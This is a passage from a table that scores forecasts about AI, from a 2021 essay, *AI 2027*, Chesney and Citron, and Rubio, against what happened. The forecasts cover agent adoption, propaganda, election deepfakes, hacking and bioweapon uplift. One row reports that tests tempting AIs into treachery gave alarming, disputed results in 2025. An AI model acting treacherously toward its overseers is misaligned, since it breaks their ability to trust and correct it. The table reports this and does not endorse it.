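| 2021 essay: AI assistants do valuable work, 2026 | Capability | 3 | 2 / 2 | Agents are in wide commercial use |
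| 2021 essay: AI friends play video games with their users, 2026 | Use | 4 | 0 / 0 | Too expensive for too little revenue |
| *AI 2027*: coding agents make substantial changes by themselves, mid-2025 | Capability | 2 | 2 / 2 | Programmers adopted them quickly |
| **Progress subtotal** | | | **8 of 10 / 8 of 10** | |
| **Harm and danger** | | | | |
| 2021 essay: AI propaganda pervades American politics, 2024 | Use | 3 | 1 / 1 | It appeared, on a smaller scale |
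| 2021 essay: the internet splits into closed political territories, 2026 | Mechanism | 4 | 0 / 0 | Most large platforms remain mixed |
| 2021 essay: AI-shaped opinion paralyzes Western governments, 2026 | Size | 4 | 0 / 0 | The split that was to cause it never came |
| 2021 essay: tests that tempt AIs into treachery give alarming, disputed results, 2025 | Mechanism | 4 | 2 / 2 | Many such tests in 2025 |
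| *AI 2027*: the best AI is a good hacker, late 2025 | Capability | 3 | 1 / 2 | Strong with human help at first, then by itself |
| *AI 2027*: it could give terrorists substantial help with bioweapons, late 2025 | Capability | 3 | 1 / 1 | Companies tightened safeguards as a precaution |
| *AI 2027*: no AI in public use misbehaves as badly as in 2023–24, late 2025 | Size | 3 | 1 / 1 | Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, partly because users prompted it |
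| *AI 2027*: China merges its AI research into one effort, mid-2026 | Mechanism | 4 | 0 / 0 | No sign of it |
| Chesney and Citron: a forger releases a fake just before a vote | Mechanism | 3 | 2 / 2 | Slovakia, 2023 |
| Chesney and Citron: such a fake changes the result | Size | 3 | Unsettled / Unsettled | Nobody has shown that one did |
| Rubio: a fake video throws the United States into crisis | Size | 4 | 0 / 0 | No known case |
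| **Harm subtotal** | | | **8 of 20 / 9 of 20** | |
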